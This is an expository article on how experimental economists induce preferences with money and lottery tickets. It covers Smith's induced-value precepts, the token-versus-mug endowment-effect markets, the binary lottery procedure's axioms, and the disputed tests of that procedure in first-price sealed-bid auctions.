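# When Assigned Payoffs Fail to Control Preferences in Economics Experiments

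## How experimenters assign preferences with money

Experimental economists test theories by having people trade, bid, bargain or vote under rules that a researcher sets, usually for real money. Most of these theories use people's preferences to predict outcomes, such as the price at which a market settles or the amount a group will spend on something all its members share. Outside the laboratory, nobody observes those preferences. If a market price differs from the forecast, the theory of markets may be wrong, or the economist may have misjudged how much buyers were willing to pay, and economists cannot tell which from the price alone.

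Experimenters assign preferences by giving subjects an object that has no use of its own, such as a token, and promising to pay a stated sum for it. The object then has an induced value, which is a value it has for the subject only because the experimenter pays for it on a known schedule. The technique works well in simple markets. In other settings, subjects have often behaved as though they held preferences other than the assigned ones, and economists have long argued about why.

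Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, developed the theory behind the technique in seminars at Purdue University between 1964 and 1967. He published it in *Experimental economics* (1976). In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980), he explained that experimenters need the technique so they can say whether people's values in one experiment differ in a specific way from people's values in another.

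### From a payment schedule to a demand curve

Suppose the experimenter promises a buyer $10 for the first unit of a nameless commodity, $7 for a second and $4 for a third. The buyer must buy the units from other subjects, who act as sellers, at the going price of $6. The first unit brings a profit of $4 and the second a profit of $1, while a third would lose $2. So the buyer takes two units and earns $5. At a price of $8 the same buyer would take one unit, and at $3 all three.

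The experimenter therefore knows this buyer's demand curve, meaning how many units the buyer will want at any price, without asking about anyone's tastes. Sellers are assigned a cost for each unit they sell and keep the price minus that cost. Adding up the individual schedules gives supply and demand for the whole market. The experimenter can see both curves, though traders usually see only their own figures.

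One benefit of assigning preferences is that the experimenter can measure how well a market works. *Incentives*, Cox and Sadiraj's handbook chapter on paying subjects, explains that the experimenter can calculate the largest total profit the traders could make together and compare it with what they do make. In the double auction, where buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers and anyone may accept, traders capture close to 100 percent of the possible gains within a few repetitions. Nobody could compute that percentage for a street market, because nobody knows what the shoppers would have paid.

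The example does not depend on its numbers. Write R(q) for the total that the experimenter pays for q units, so that in the example R(1) = 10, R(2) = 17 and R(3) = 21. A buyer who gets q units at price p keeps R(q) − pq. Let U stand for the satisfaction the buyer gets from money, and assume only that U rises as money rises. The buyer chooses q to make U[R(q) − pq] as large as possible. With a smooth schedule on which each further unit earns less than the one before, the best quantity is the one at which a small change in q makes no difference:

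[R′(q) − p] × U′ = 0

Here R′(q) is the payment for a little more of the commodity, and U′ is the satisfaction from a little more money. Since U′ is positive, the bracket must be zero, so R′(q) = p. The buyer keeps buying until the payment for the next unit has fallen to the price. The method's strength is that this condition does not depend on U. A rich student and a poor one may value an extra dollar differently, but they have the same demand if they hold the same schedule.

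Smith shows that the same cancellation works for trade-offs between two goods. Each subject might earn V(y, X) for keeping y units of a private good when the group has chosen X units of a shared public good. The rate at which the subject should be willing to trade one good for the other is a ratio with U′ in both the numerator and the denominator, so U′ cancels and only V matters. The experimenter can even make X a benefit to some members and a nuisance to others. The argument requires each choice to lead to a definite sum of money. When payoffs depend on chance, the shape of U matters again, and the experimenter needs a further device to control attitudes to risk.

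Smith argues that induced value is also common outside the laboratory, so the method is less artificial than it may seem. Shares, bonds, options and paper money all have value because of the claims they give their holders. An investor with no claim on Chrysler's earnings or assets would have had no more reason to buy its stock than a subject has to buy tokens that nobody will redeem.

### The conditions for control

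In *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982), Smith set out the conditions under which payments control preferences. He credited three of the four below to the economist Louis Wilde. Nonsatiation means that the subject always prefers more of the reward medium (whatever the experimenter pays in, usually money) to less. Saliency means that the reward depends on what the subject does, in a way the subject understands. Healy points out in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, that a flat fee for turning up is not salient. Dominance means that the rewards outweigh anything else the subject likes or dislikes about the task. Privacy means that each subject knows only his or her own payoffs.

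Dominance is the hardest of these to check. Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, writes it as an inequality. If the choice that the theory predicts pays v₀, an alternative pays v₁, and δ is the subjective cost of making the first choice instead of the second, then the design satisfies dominance only when v₀ > v₁ + δ. In the example above, the buyer earns $5 from two units and $4 from one. If avoiding the bother of a second trade is worth $1 or more to the buyer, dominance fails, and buying only one unit is not evidence against the theory of demand. No one has an objective measure of δ, so Harrison recommends that experimenters report the range of δ for which their design satisfies dominance and let readers judge whether their subjects' δ falls within it.

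### Smith's own reservations

Smith anticipated most of this. His 1980 paper states nonsatiation for a "costless" choice by an "autonomous" individual. A second precept, which he calls complexity, covers cases where the choice has a cost or the individual is not autonomous. He writes that experimenters must assume people attach their own values to the process of making a decision, to its end result, and to the rewards of the other people involved.

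The process comes first because it threatens even the plainest market experiment. Watching quotations and making bids is work, and some subjects find it arduous. Smith therefore replaces U(M), satisfaction from money, with U(M, E), where E is the effort that a subject spends to get the money. If effort is the same however many units the subject buys, the demand curve stays where it was. If each further unit takes further effort, the buyer's rule changes from R′(q) = p to

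R′(q) = p + c(q)

where c(q) is the sum of money that would just make up for the effort of one more unit. The buyer behaves as if the price were higher than it is. The experimenter knows R′ and p but has no way to observe c. This is the reasoning behind Smith's remark that a reward medium induces a gross value while the net value, after subtracting the subjective costs, stays indeterminate. He calls it a "principle of indeterminacy", and adds that in many laboratory experiments simple design choices get round it in practice.

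The usual choices are to make the reward large relative to the difficulty of the task and to pay a small commission on every trade. In two market experiments reported in the 1980 paper, with 27 and 47 subjects, each buyer and seller received 5 cents per trade on top of any profit. The commission matters because the last worthwhile trade in a market may bring one side almost no profit, and a subject who gains nothing from a trade has no reason to make the effort. Five cents is enough to offset any c below that amount, but if c is higher, the experimenter still has to guess whether the subject will trade.

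Subjects may also value the result apart from the money. Smith discusses subjects who enjoy making a profit, even a make-believe one, as they would enjoy scoring in a game. He sees little problem with this, since a subject who prefers higher scores will make the same choices as one who likes money, and the two motives reinforce each other. But he is wary of relying on this enjoyment, because he expects results to vary more with the experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task when instructions merely ask subjects to act as if profits were real.

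Subjects may also care about other people's rewards. They may be generous, envious or keen on equal shares, and any of these motives can conflict with the payment schedule. Smith thought that privacy usually solved this problem, because a trader who does not know what the others earn cannot compare. Evidence from markets supports this explanation. Cox and Sadiraj describe a severe test in which all buyers have one value, all sellers have one cost, and one side has more units than the other. In theory, the side with fewer units takes the entire gain. With private values and a small commission, the double auction stays highly efficient. When the experimenter makes values and costs public, prices reach the predicted level less readily. But experimenters cannot hide payoffs when they test the many theories of bargaining and strategy that apply only to players who know each other's payoffs.

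Economists call the values that people already place on an object "home-grown values". Rutström (1998) studied auctions as a way to elicit these values and compared the results with earlier ones from induced values. Motives can be homegrown too. A homegrown motive is a preference that the subject brings to the experiment, not one that the experimenter assigns. Examples include a dislike of tedious work, a wish to be fair, and a taste for winning.

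Smith's precepts allow for such motives and set conditions for outweighing or excluding them. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods* (2026), objects that this treats the subject's own motives and the experimenter's payments as separate, when the payment may alter the motive. Someone who enjoys puzzles may lose interest once a researcher starts paying for solutions, and a very small payment may suggest to subjects that the task is unimportant. If so, dominance is less straightforward than v₀ > v₁ + δ suggests, because δ can change when v₀ does. Gneezy also thinks induced values are misleading when the aim is to measure what people prefer. That seems right, but the method was never suited to that aim, since Smith devised it to hold preferences fixed while he studied markets.

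### Tokens and mugs

The best-known demonstration that the method can work was a control in an experiment. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) tested whether people value an object more once they own it. The experimenters first ran markets in tokens with 44 students at Cornell University. They told each token owner in writing that the token was worth a particular sum "because the experimenter will give you this much money for it". The sums varied by student, from $0.25 to $8.75. Owners marked on a form the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy a token to cash in. The experimenters announced the price at which supply equaled demand, then paid three buyers and three sellers, chosen at random, according to their forms.

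The experimenters could calculate from the assigned values that 11 tokens should change hands in each market. The three markets produced 12, 11 and 10 trades, each time at exactly the predicted price.

Then the experimenters gave a coffee mug, which sold for $6 at the university bookstore, to every second student and ran four more markets under almost the same rules. They had not assigned values to the mugs, but because chance decided who got one, about half of the 22 owners should have valued their mug less than some student without one did. About 11 mugs should therefore have changed hands in each market, as with the tokens, but only 4, 1, 2 and 2 did. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay $2.75 in the first mug market and $2.25 in the later ones. Over the first four experiments in the paper, tokens traded at 91 percent of the predicted volume, compared with 31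 percent for mugs, pens and cheap binoculars.

The token markets rule out confusion about the forms and a habit of asking high and offering low, since either should have reduced trading in tokens too. A fifth experiment drew the price at random, so that no one could influence it, and the gap remained. Subjects made 13 of 14 and 16 of 17 predicted trades in tokens, but only 6 trades in mugs, where chance implied 14.5. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that owners of mugs really wanted them more than the others did. In their view, tokens escape the effect because a token is only a claim on money, like a $5 bill, which a person can sell for $6 without feeling a loss.

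It is less clear how much the money contributed. The token markets in the third and fourth experiments paid nothing, yet subjects made 36 of the 43.5 trades that the assigned values implied (83 percent). In the two experiments that paid a few students, subjects made 59 of 61 (97 percent). The paid and unpaid experiments took place at different universities and used different forms, so payment may not explain the gap. With or without payment, most students who read that a token was worth $4.25 acted as if it was. This is the game value that Smith described, and nothing in this task competed with it. The token had no use, its owner did not know what it was worth to anyone else, and finding the right answer only required comparing two numbers.

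### Other motives and misunderstanding

At a price of $6, the buyer with the $10, $7 and $4 schedule would earn an extra dollar by taking a second unit, but might take only one. The buyer may understand the schedule perfectly and care about something besides the extra dollar. Perhaps haggling is unpleasant, or it seems mean to press a seller over so little. Or the buyer may want every dollar on offer but have misread the schedule. A buyer who took $7 to be the total payment for two units, when it is the payment for the second alone, would expect to spend $12 and get $7 back, and would sensibly stop at one unit to avoid an imagined loss of $5.

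Economists call the second case a game-form misconception, a mistaken idea of how choices lead to payoffs. It violates the saliency condition, which requires subjects to understand the link between their actions and rewards. Freeman and Kimbrough (2022) argue that without that understanding, the experimenter has lost control. The purchase looks the same in both cases, so an experimenter who sees only the data could confuse a mistake with a preference.

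The two cases have different remedies, though, so experimenters can test which one they are facing. Cox and Sadiraj observe that larger payoffs may help with a lazy or distracted subject but need not help one who is confident and wrong. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, the buyer who disliked haggling would give up $10 by stopping at one unit and might well decide to put up with the haggling. The buyer who misread the sheet would expect to lose $50 overall by taking two units, and would have more reason than before to stop at one. That buyer needs a practice round that ends with a calculation of the profit from two units.

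## The binary lottery procedure and what it assumes

In the market examples so far, the buyer knew the price before choosing a quantity, so each choice led to a definite profit. Suppose instead that the buyer with the $10, $7 and $4 schedule must order before a coin flip sets the price at $5 or $8. An order for one unit brings a profit of $5 or $2, an average of $3.50. An order for two brings $7 or $1, an average of $4. A risk-neutral buyer, who ranks gambles by their average payoff alone, orders two. A risk-averse buyer, who will give up some average payoff for less variation, may order only one.

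Economists usually describe such choices with expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the satisfaction from each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If the satisfaction from M dollars is √M, one unit is worth (√5 + √2)/2 = 1.825 and two units are worth (√7 + √1)/2 = 1.823, so this buyer orders one. When the price was known, U′ multiplied a single bracket and dropped out of the buyer's rule. With two possible prices, the rule has a bracket for each price and U′ takes a different value in each, so it no longer cancels. The experimenter has assigned the buyer a value for every unit but not an attitude to risk.

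Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, point out that this leaves the economist unable to tell whether the theory is wrong or the guess about subjects' attitudes to risk is wrong. Paying in laboratory "francs" at a fixed exchange rate does not help, since each franc is still worth a fixed amount of money. An experimenter could measure each subject's attitude to risk separately and allow for it in the analysis. The binary lottery procedure is meant to assign that attitude instead.

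### Two prizes and a straight line

Under the procedure, the experimenter pays subjects in tickets, which are points that each add a fixed amount to the chance of winning a prize. The subject ends up with either a high prize H or a low prize L, which is often nothing. If p is the chance of the high prize, expected utility is

pU(H) + (1 − p)U(L) = U(L) + p[U(H) − U(L)]

The term in square brackets is a fixed positive number for anyone who prefers the high prize. Every extra percentage point of p therefore adds the same amount of expected utility, whether it raises the chance from 10 to 11 percent or from 90 to 91. A utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set U(L) = 0 and U(H) = 1, which makes expected utility equal to p. The shape of U doesn't matter because the subject can receive only two prizes, and any two points lie on a straight line. If there were a third prize between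 them, its utility would matter, and so would the shape of U.

Suppose the experimenter now gives the buyer ten tickets for each dollar of profit, and each ticket adds 1 percentage point to the chance of winning $20. Ordering one unit brings 50 or 20 tickets, for an overall chance of 35 percent. Ordering two brings 70 or 10, for an overall chance of 40 percent. The buyer with the square-root curve should now order two, as should anyone who prefers $20 to nothing.

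A buyer who ordered three units and faced the $8 price would lose $3, which would translate into an impossible minus 30 percent chance of winning. The experimenter therefore has to work out the best and worst possible results beforehand and fit them between 0 and 100 percent. In this case, an endowment of 30 tickets would be enough, since the largest possible profit is $7. The endowment adds the same amount to every option, so it does not change their ranking.

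In theory, neither the size of the prizes nor money won earlier in the session affects what the subject should choose. A subject paid directly in money may gamble more freely after winning $50. Berg and colleagues point out that with tickets, the new wealth changes U(H) and U(L), but the line between them stays straight. The argument applies whether the subject chooses alone or plays against others.

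The binary lottery procedure does not apply to everything a subject cares about. Berg and colleagues write the two utilities as U(H, X) and U(L, X), where X stands for whatever else matters to the subject, and the algebra works only if X is the same for every option. A bidder who enjoys winning an auction, apart from the profit, can get more of that enjoyment by bidding higher, so X depends on the bid. Lottery tickets would not remove this motive even if they controlled attitudes to risk perfectly.

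### Assigning other attitudes to risk

An experimenter may want subjects who are risk averse or risk seeking, for instance to see how risk-seeking traders affect market prices. To do this, the experimenter lets subjects earn points and converts the points into a chance of winning, p, through a curve, p = V(points). A subject who maximises the chance of winning then acts as if V were their utility function for points.

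Berg and colleagues use the example V = (points/2)², with earnings between 0 and 2 points. One point gives a 25 percent chance of the prize, and two points make it certain. A coin flip for two points or none averages one point, but it gives a 50 percent chance of the prize, twice the chance from one sure point. The subject should therefore choose the coin flip over any sure offer below about 1.41 points. If V were √(points/2) instead, one sure point would give a 71 percent chance, and the same subject should choose it over the coin flip. When subjects are paid in lottery tickets, V is a straight line.

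The equipment is simple. In some experiments, Berg and co-workers used a spinner and sized its winning area according to the subject's points. Rietz drew a ticket from a box of tickets numbered from 1 to 1,000, and the subject won if the ticket's number was no higher than his or her points.

### Where the idea came from

*The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Oechssler and Sofianos, 2019) credits the statistician Cedric Smith with first proposing the procedure. In 1961, fifteen years before Vernon Smith published his theory of induced value, Cedric Smith suggested measuring the strength of people's beliefs by finding the odds at which they would bet on them. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia, 2021) counts him among a few scholars who accepted that beliefs could be treated as personal probabilities but thought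 the theory had to allow for vagueness. Paying in lottery tickets is useful for measuring beliefs through bets because a bet for money reflects the bettor's attitude to risk as well as the belief, and experimenters now use tickets to pay people for the probabilities they state.

Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf arrived at the procedure independently in 1979, while looking for a way to test John Nash's theory of bargaining. The theory predicts which agreement two bargainers will reach from the utility each possible agreement would give them. Some earlier experimenters had treated dollars as utility, which assumes that every bargainer is risk neutral. That is a poor assumption for testing a theory in which people's differing attitudes to risk can change the outcome.

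Roth and Malouf (1982) recount their solution in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*. It starts from what a utility number means. If a bargainer's best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, an agreement with a utility of 0.4 is one the bargainer finds as good as a 40 percent chance of the best outcome and a 60 percent chance of the worst. Ordinarily, an experimenter would have to find that number by offering the bargainer a series of gambles. But if the agreements are themselves gambles between the best and worst outcomes, the experimenter already knows the utility of each, because it equals the chance of the best outcome. Roth and Malouf therefore had pairs of players divide lottery tickets. Each player had a personal prize, and a player with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning it.

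A player's utility from a deal is then his or her share of the tickets, whatever the prize. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, point out that players who know which divisions the rules allow therefore know everything that Nash's theory takes into account, even if they don't know the size of the other player's prize. The theory predicts the same division when both prizes are $1 as when one is $1.25 and the other $3.75. Players who knew both prizes did not bargain as predicted, though the reason may be unrelated to risk.

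Roth and Malouf needed only the linear case. *Controlling Preferences for Lotteries on Units of Experimental Exchange* (Berg, Daley and colleagues, 1986) introduced the more general scheme, in which the experimenter can "decree beforehand" how subjects will rank gambles over points.

### The two axioms

The derivation above used expected utility theory, but the procedure requires weaker assumptions. Oechssler and Sofianos name two axioms. Monotonicity means that a person choosing between two gambles for the same pair of prizes prefers the one with the better chance of the high prize. Reduction of compound lotteries means that a person treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery with the same overall chances. Such a person values a coin flip between a 70 percent and a 10 percent chance of $20 exactly as much as a 40 percent chance of $20.

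Take an option that yields t₁ tickets with probability q₁, t₂ tickets with probability q₂, and so on, where each ticket is worth one percentage point. By reduction, the subject regards it as a single gamble with a winning chance, in percent, of

q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + …

By monotonicity, the subject picks the option with the largest value of this sum. The sum is the average number of tickets, so we can conclude, without using a utility function, that the subject is risk neutral in tickets.

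People who break expected utility theory in other ways can therefore still behave as the procedure requires. An important example is rank-dependent utility, in which people distort probabilities before acting on them. Someone facing a chance p of the high prize gives that prize a weight w(p), which may be above or below p, and gives the low prize the remaining weight, 1 − w(p). With the utilities of the prizes set at 1 and 0 as before, the value of the gamble is w(p). If the person reduces compound lotteries first and w always rises with p, whatever makes p largest also makes w(p) largest, so the procedure still works. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, prove this for subjects who report probabilities, but the same reasoning covers choices between gambles. Berg and colleagues' condition that preferences must be linear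 in probabilities is therefore stricter than necessary, since w(p) is usually a curve.

The proviso about reduction matters. Suppose w(p) = p², and compare a coin flip for 72 or 16 tickets with a coin flip for 84 or none. The overall chances of winning are 44 and 42 percent. A person who first reduces each option to its overall chance gets values of 0.44² = 0.194 and 0.42² = 0.176, and correctly takes the first option. Another person with the same w might value each batch of tickets separately and then weight the two sides of the coin, giving the better side a weight of w(0.5) = 0.25 and the worse side 0.75. The first option is then worth 0.25 × 0.72² + 0.75 × 0.16² = 0.149 and the second is worth 0.25 × 0.84² = 0.176, so this person takes the option with the lower chance of winning.

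Reduction is much more doubtful than monotonicity. Few people would violate monotonicity by knowingly choosing a 40 percent chance of a prize over a 44 percent chance of the same prize. But *Allocation without Reduction* (2021), a theoretical paper that drops the reduction axiom, cites four experimental studies as evidence that people often fail to reduce compound lotteries. The procedure has to rely on reduction because, whenever the number of tickets depends on chance, the subject faces one lottery for the tickets and another for the prize. If each option gave a definite number of tickets, monotonicity alone would settle the choice, but then there would be no risk in tickets for the subject to have an attitude about.

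How experimenters pay for the whole session may matter too. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) found no violations of the axiom among subjects who made a single choice. It did find violations in its main test, where subjects made many choices and were paid for one drawn at random, a common practice. The published version concludes that a form of rank-dependent utility describes behavior in that test better than expected utility does. Random selection adds another lottery to those in the task, so experimenters who use it along with tickets ask subjects to reduce three stages to one.

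Berg and colleagues observe that the procedure relies on only some of the axioms of expected utility theory, and conclude that "to reject induction is to reject expected utility theory". That is right if the subject understands the tickets, but a subject with a game-form misconception about them may satisfy those axioms and still choose the wrong option.

### Tickets treated as money

An experiment by Oechssler and Sofianos with students in Heidelberg shows how easily this can go wrong. Each student picked one of four lotteries, and a coin flip decided how many tickets (which they called tokens) the student got. Each ticket gave a 1 percent chance of winning €5. A student with 72 tickets, for example, rolled two ten-sided dice to get a number from 1 to 100 and won if it was 72 or less.

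| Tickets if heads | Tickets if tails | Average tickets | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 38 | 6.164 |
| 52 | 28 | 40 | 6.251 |
| 72 | 16 | 44 | 6.243 |
| 84 | 0 | 42 | 4.583 |

The third lottery gives the best overall chance of the €5, at 44 percent. A student whose satisfaction from money follows a square-root curve should choose it as readily as anyone else, because a chance p of €5 is worth p × √5 to that student, which is 0.98 for the third lottery and 0.89 for the second.

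Now suppose the student applies the square root to the tickets, as if they were euros. The second lottery then scores higher, 6.251 to 6.243. It feels safer because its worst result is 28 tickets instead of 16. But choosing it lowers the chance of winning from 44 to 40 percent, and the student gets €5 or nothing either way. Caution would make sense if the student could keep the tickets as money, but here it only makes getting nothing more likely.

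The mistake also costs little. Four percentage points of €5 is 20 cents on average, and a coin flip decided whether this task or another one counted for payment, so the expected loss was only 10 cents. Under Harrison's inequality for dominance, a student who would pay more than 10 cents to avoid averaging four pairs of numbers has no reason to find the best lottery.

A student may pick the third lottery without following the procedure's logic. The square-root curve ranks the second lottery only slightly above the third, and a slightly straighter curve reverses the order. If the student values t tickets at t raised to the power 0.6, which is still risk averse, the third lottery is worth 9.15 and the second 9.04. A mildly risk-averse student who treats tickets like money can therefore make the same choice as one who understands the procedure. Only about a third of the Heidelberg students chose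 the third lottery, and even that share may overstate how many were maximising their chance of winning.

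## Tests of the procedure in auctions

Decades before the Heidelberg experiment, economists tried the binary lottery procedure in auctions. Laboratory bidders regularly bid more than theory predicted for risk-neutral bidders, and risk aversion seemed to explain the difference. If it did, paying bidders in lottery tickets should lower their bids by the exact amount that theory predicts.

### Why high bids looked like risk aversion

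In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid. In the laboratory, the experimenter randomly assigns each bidder a value for the object, with every amount from zero to, say, $10 equally likely, and tells only that bidder what it is. The experimenter pays the winner his or her value minus the bid and pays the losers nothing.

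A bidder with a value of $8 makes no profit by bidding $8. A lower bid brings a larger profit if it wins, but it wins less often. To find the best compromise with four bidders, suppose the three rivals each bid three quarters of their value. A bid of b beats one rival if that rival's value is below 4b/3, which has a probability of 4b/30. It beats all three with probability (4b/30)³, so the expected profit for a bidder with value v is

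(v − b) × (4b/30)³

The bidder's average profit is largest when b = 3(v − b), or b = 3v/4. The bidder with the $8 value should therefore bid $6, which wins 51 percent of the time and earns $1.02 on average. A bid of $6.50 wins 65 percent of the time but earns 98 cents on average. If all four bid three quarters of their values, none can gain by changing alone, so their bids form a Nash equilibrium. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that, for any number n of risk-neutral bidders, each bids (n − 1)/n of value.

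A risk-averse bidder may prefer the $6.50 bid because it gives a better chance of a smaller profit. If satisfaction is the square root of profit, the best bid rises to 6/7 of value, or $6.86. In *Experimental Development of Sealed-Bid Auction Theory*, Cox, Smith and Walker (1985) use a more general model in which satisfaction is profit raised to a power r, and the bid is (n − 1)/(n − 1 + r) of value. A risk-neutral bidder has an r of 1 and the square-root bidder an r of ½. They let r vary from person to person because bidders facing the same auction bid differently, and the differences were significant in 13 of 23 groups. Tripling every payoff left bids unchanged, as the model predicts.

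Other explanations fit the same bids. Cox and colleagues point out that a risk-neutral bidder who underrates the chance of winning will bid exactly like a risk-averse one. For example, a risk-neutral bidder who squares every probability, treating a 50 percent chance as 25 percent, also bids 6/7 of value. *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions* (Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker, 2022) separated the two explanations by varying the highest bid a computerised opponent could make. It found evidence for both, along with many violations that random error could not explain. Bidders may also bid high because they enjoy winning.

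### Money first, then tickets

Cox and colleagues knew of no earlier test of the procedure in a market. They had twelve subjects bid in groups of four, first in 20 auctions for money and then in 20 for lottery tickets. In the second set, the winning bidder received one ticket for each cent of profit, and each ticket gave a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $7.50. A bidder who valued the object at $8 and won it for $6 therefore had a 20 percent chance of the prize. Bidders who lost either the auction or the lottery got 25 cents.

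When bidding for money, ten of the twelve subjects bid significantly above the risk-neutral level. Only one of those ten became risk neutral when bidding for tickets. Six of the twelve lowered their bids relative to the prediction when bidding for tickets, which is about as many as would be expected by chance. Eight subjects came back for another 20 ticket auctions, and the result did not change for any of them.

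The researchers blamed the axiom of reduction of compound lotteries, since the prize draw adds a second lottery to the auction. But treating tickets as money would have the same effect, because a bidder with square-root utility would still bid 6/7 of value.

Another twelve subjects took part in a test without a second lottery. After a set of ordinary money auctions, the experimenters paid winners in proportion to the square of their profit, so that a profit of 20 cents paid 8 cents, 50 cents paid 50 cents, and $1 paid $2. This makes a square-root bidder's utility linear in profit, which should lower the bid to three quarters of value. Eight of the twelve bid lower on average. But contrary to the model of risk aversion, subjects bid lower when the possible profit was under 50 cents and higher when it was above, as if they were trying to earn about what they had earned before.

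### How little a high bid costs

Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that economists should judge bids by how much expected payoff they lose, not by how far they are from the predicted bid. By that measure, he found the evidence against the simple models too weak to reject them. In the example above, bidding $6.50 instead of $6 misses the prediction by 50 cents but lowers expected earnings by only about 5 cents. With the 1985 ticket payments, the same mistake costs about 3.5 cents, because each ticket adds a 0.1 percent chance of an extra $7.25 and so is worth less than a cent. Like the Heidelberg task, these auctions may therefore fail the dominance condition.

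*Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (Cox, Smith and Walker 1992), a reply to Harrison's paper of the same title, objects that his figures describe the median bid. That bid seldom wins, so changing it hardly affects earnings. Cox, Smith and Walker add that experiments with up to 20 times the usual payoffs did not lower bids, which is hard to explain if subjects overbid only because it costs them little. In one of their series, bidders earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, when risk-neutral bidding would have earned them $48.42. That comparison overstates the incentive to bid less, because it assumes that everyone lowers their bids, and a bidder who does so alone gains far less. The evidence from larger payoffs is more convincing, but it comes from money auctions, so it leaves open whether subjects who have already settled on a way of bidding will revise it for a few cents'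 worth of tickets.

### Experience with money and with tickets

The same three researchers then gave the procedure its best chance by selecting subjects whose money bids fitted their model especially well. They called the results "very disappointing". They next tried subjects who had never bid in an auction, with better results. In Walker, Smith and Cox (1990), *Inducing Risk-Neutral Preferences*, half of these inexperienced subjects made bids that did not differ significantly from the risk-neutral level, more than twice the number who did so for money.

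Rietz (1992), in *Implementing and Testing Risk Preference Induction Mechanisms in Experimental Sealed Bid Auctions*, a working paper published in a journal the next year, concluded that subjects need to learn about tickets in a simple setting. He had some of them practise in second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid is the bidder's own value for the object, whatever the others do. Bidding less cannot lower the price and may lose a profitable purchase, while bidding more changes the result only when it wins the object at a price above its value. Subjects could therefore get used to tickets without guessing their rivals' bids.

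Berg and colleagues pooled data from four-bidder auctions run by Harrison, by Walker and colleagues, and by Rietz. For each kind of payment and experience, they fitted a straight line relating overbidding (the bid minus three quarters of the value) to value. The slope should be zero for risk-neutral bidders and positive for risk-averse ones. The last column below converts each slope into the rise in the bid for every extra dollar of value.

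| Payment and earlier experience | Slope of overbidding | Rise in bid per extra dollar of value |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.1067 | 85.7 cents |
| Tickets, after money auctions | 0.1096 | 86.0 cents |
| Tickets, no auction experience | 0.0542 | 80.4 cents |
| Tickets, after ticket auctions | 0.0067 | 75.7 cents |
| Tickets, after second-price ticket auctions | −0.0114 | 73.9 cents |

The slope in the money auctions is almost exactly what the square-root bidder would produce. When subjects moved from money to tickets, the slope did not fall, although the whole line moved down somewhat. When subjects began with tickets, about half of the slope disappeared. Rietz calls the effect of earlier money auctions hysteresis, meaning an effect that outlasts its cause. A subject who is used to bidding about 85 percent of value can keep doing so when the payment changes, and loses very little by it.

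This weakens the conclusion that Cox and colleagues drew in 1985, because all twelve of their subjects had bid for money first. Testing the same people under both payments lets each person serve as his or her own comparison, but here the first half of the session may have distorted the results of the second. If the procedure had failed because people are generally unable to combine two lotteries, inexperienced subjects should not have responded to tickets either, but many did.

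Rietz's practice auctions also suggest that tickets can work. The overbidding slope was slightly below zero, whereas it would have been 0.25 if subjects had merely carried over the habit of bidding close to their full value from second-price auctions. Cox and colleagues found this promising but noted in 1992 that Rietz's samples were very small and that nobody had repeated the work. They also thought his result might have depended on his rule against bidding above value.

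The slope of 0.0067 for subjects with ticket experience may hide large differences between individuals. When Walker and colleagues brought back most of their inexperienced subjects for more ticket auctions, the subjects did not stay close to risk neutral. Many bid as if they were risk seeking, which hardly ever happens with money. When subjects paid in money were retested, 80 percent bid much as before. Cox and colleagues knew of no one else who had retested subjects with tickets, so the pooled slope is probably based largely on these same bidders. If one person raises the bid by 85 cents for each extra dollar of value and another by 65 cents, their average is the risk-neutral 75 cents, though neither is risk neutral. That may be acceptable to an experimenter who needs only the group's average bid, but it doesn't help test a theory of how each person bids.

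Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Berg and colleagues call the procedure "a powerful experimental tool". Berg and Dickhaut had helped devise its general form, and their co-author Rietz ran one of the three sets of experiments they pooled. Cox, Smith and Walker had built the model that attributed high bids to risk aversion, and if tickets worked properly and bids stayed high, that would be evidence against it.

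### Testing two theories at once

Alvin Roth, who with Malouf had introduced tickets into bargaining experiments, drew that conclusion with John Kagel. They argued that anyone who maximises expected utility must become risk neutral when bidding for tickets, so if bids stay high, risk aversion was not the cause. They also pointed to auctions in which subjects bid more than their value, even though attitudes to risk should not have affected their bids. Cox and colleagues replied that expected utility theory may describe simple gambles well but still fail when the experimenter adds another lottery. They cited work by W. V. Harlow, who found that people who overbid more tended to be more risk averse, as measured by choices between gambles, two psychological surveys and blood samples.

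The two sides could disagree completely because the prediction that people bid three quarters of their value depends on a theory of bidding as well as on the tickets. Cox and colleagues themselves call the experiment a "joint test". Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, describe a consensus that the procedure is fine in theory but does not work, and object that several of the tests behind that consensus need a strong assumption about Nash equilibrium. The procedure itself does not need that assumption. Even if the tickets made a bidder perfectly risk neutral, the bidder could still miss the predicted bid by guessing wrong about the other bidders.

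How much a wrong guess matters depends on the kind of error. In the calculation for four bidders, if the rivals bid 85 percent of their values instead of three quarters, each bid wins less often, but the best bid is still 3v/4. If each rival also adds a fixed 40 cents, perhaps for the pleasure of winning, the chance of winning depends on (b − 0.40)³, and the best bid becomes 3v/4 plus 10 cents. The best bid still rises by 75 cents for each extra dollar of value. The slopes that Berg and colleagues report can therefore be informative even when bidders are not in equilibrium.

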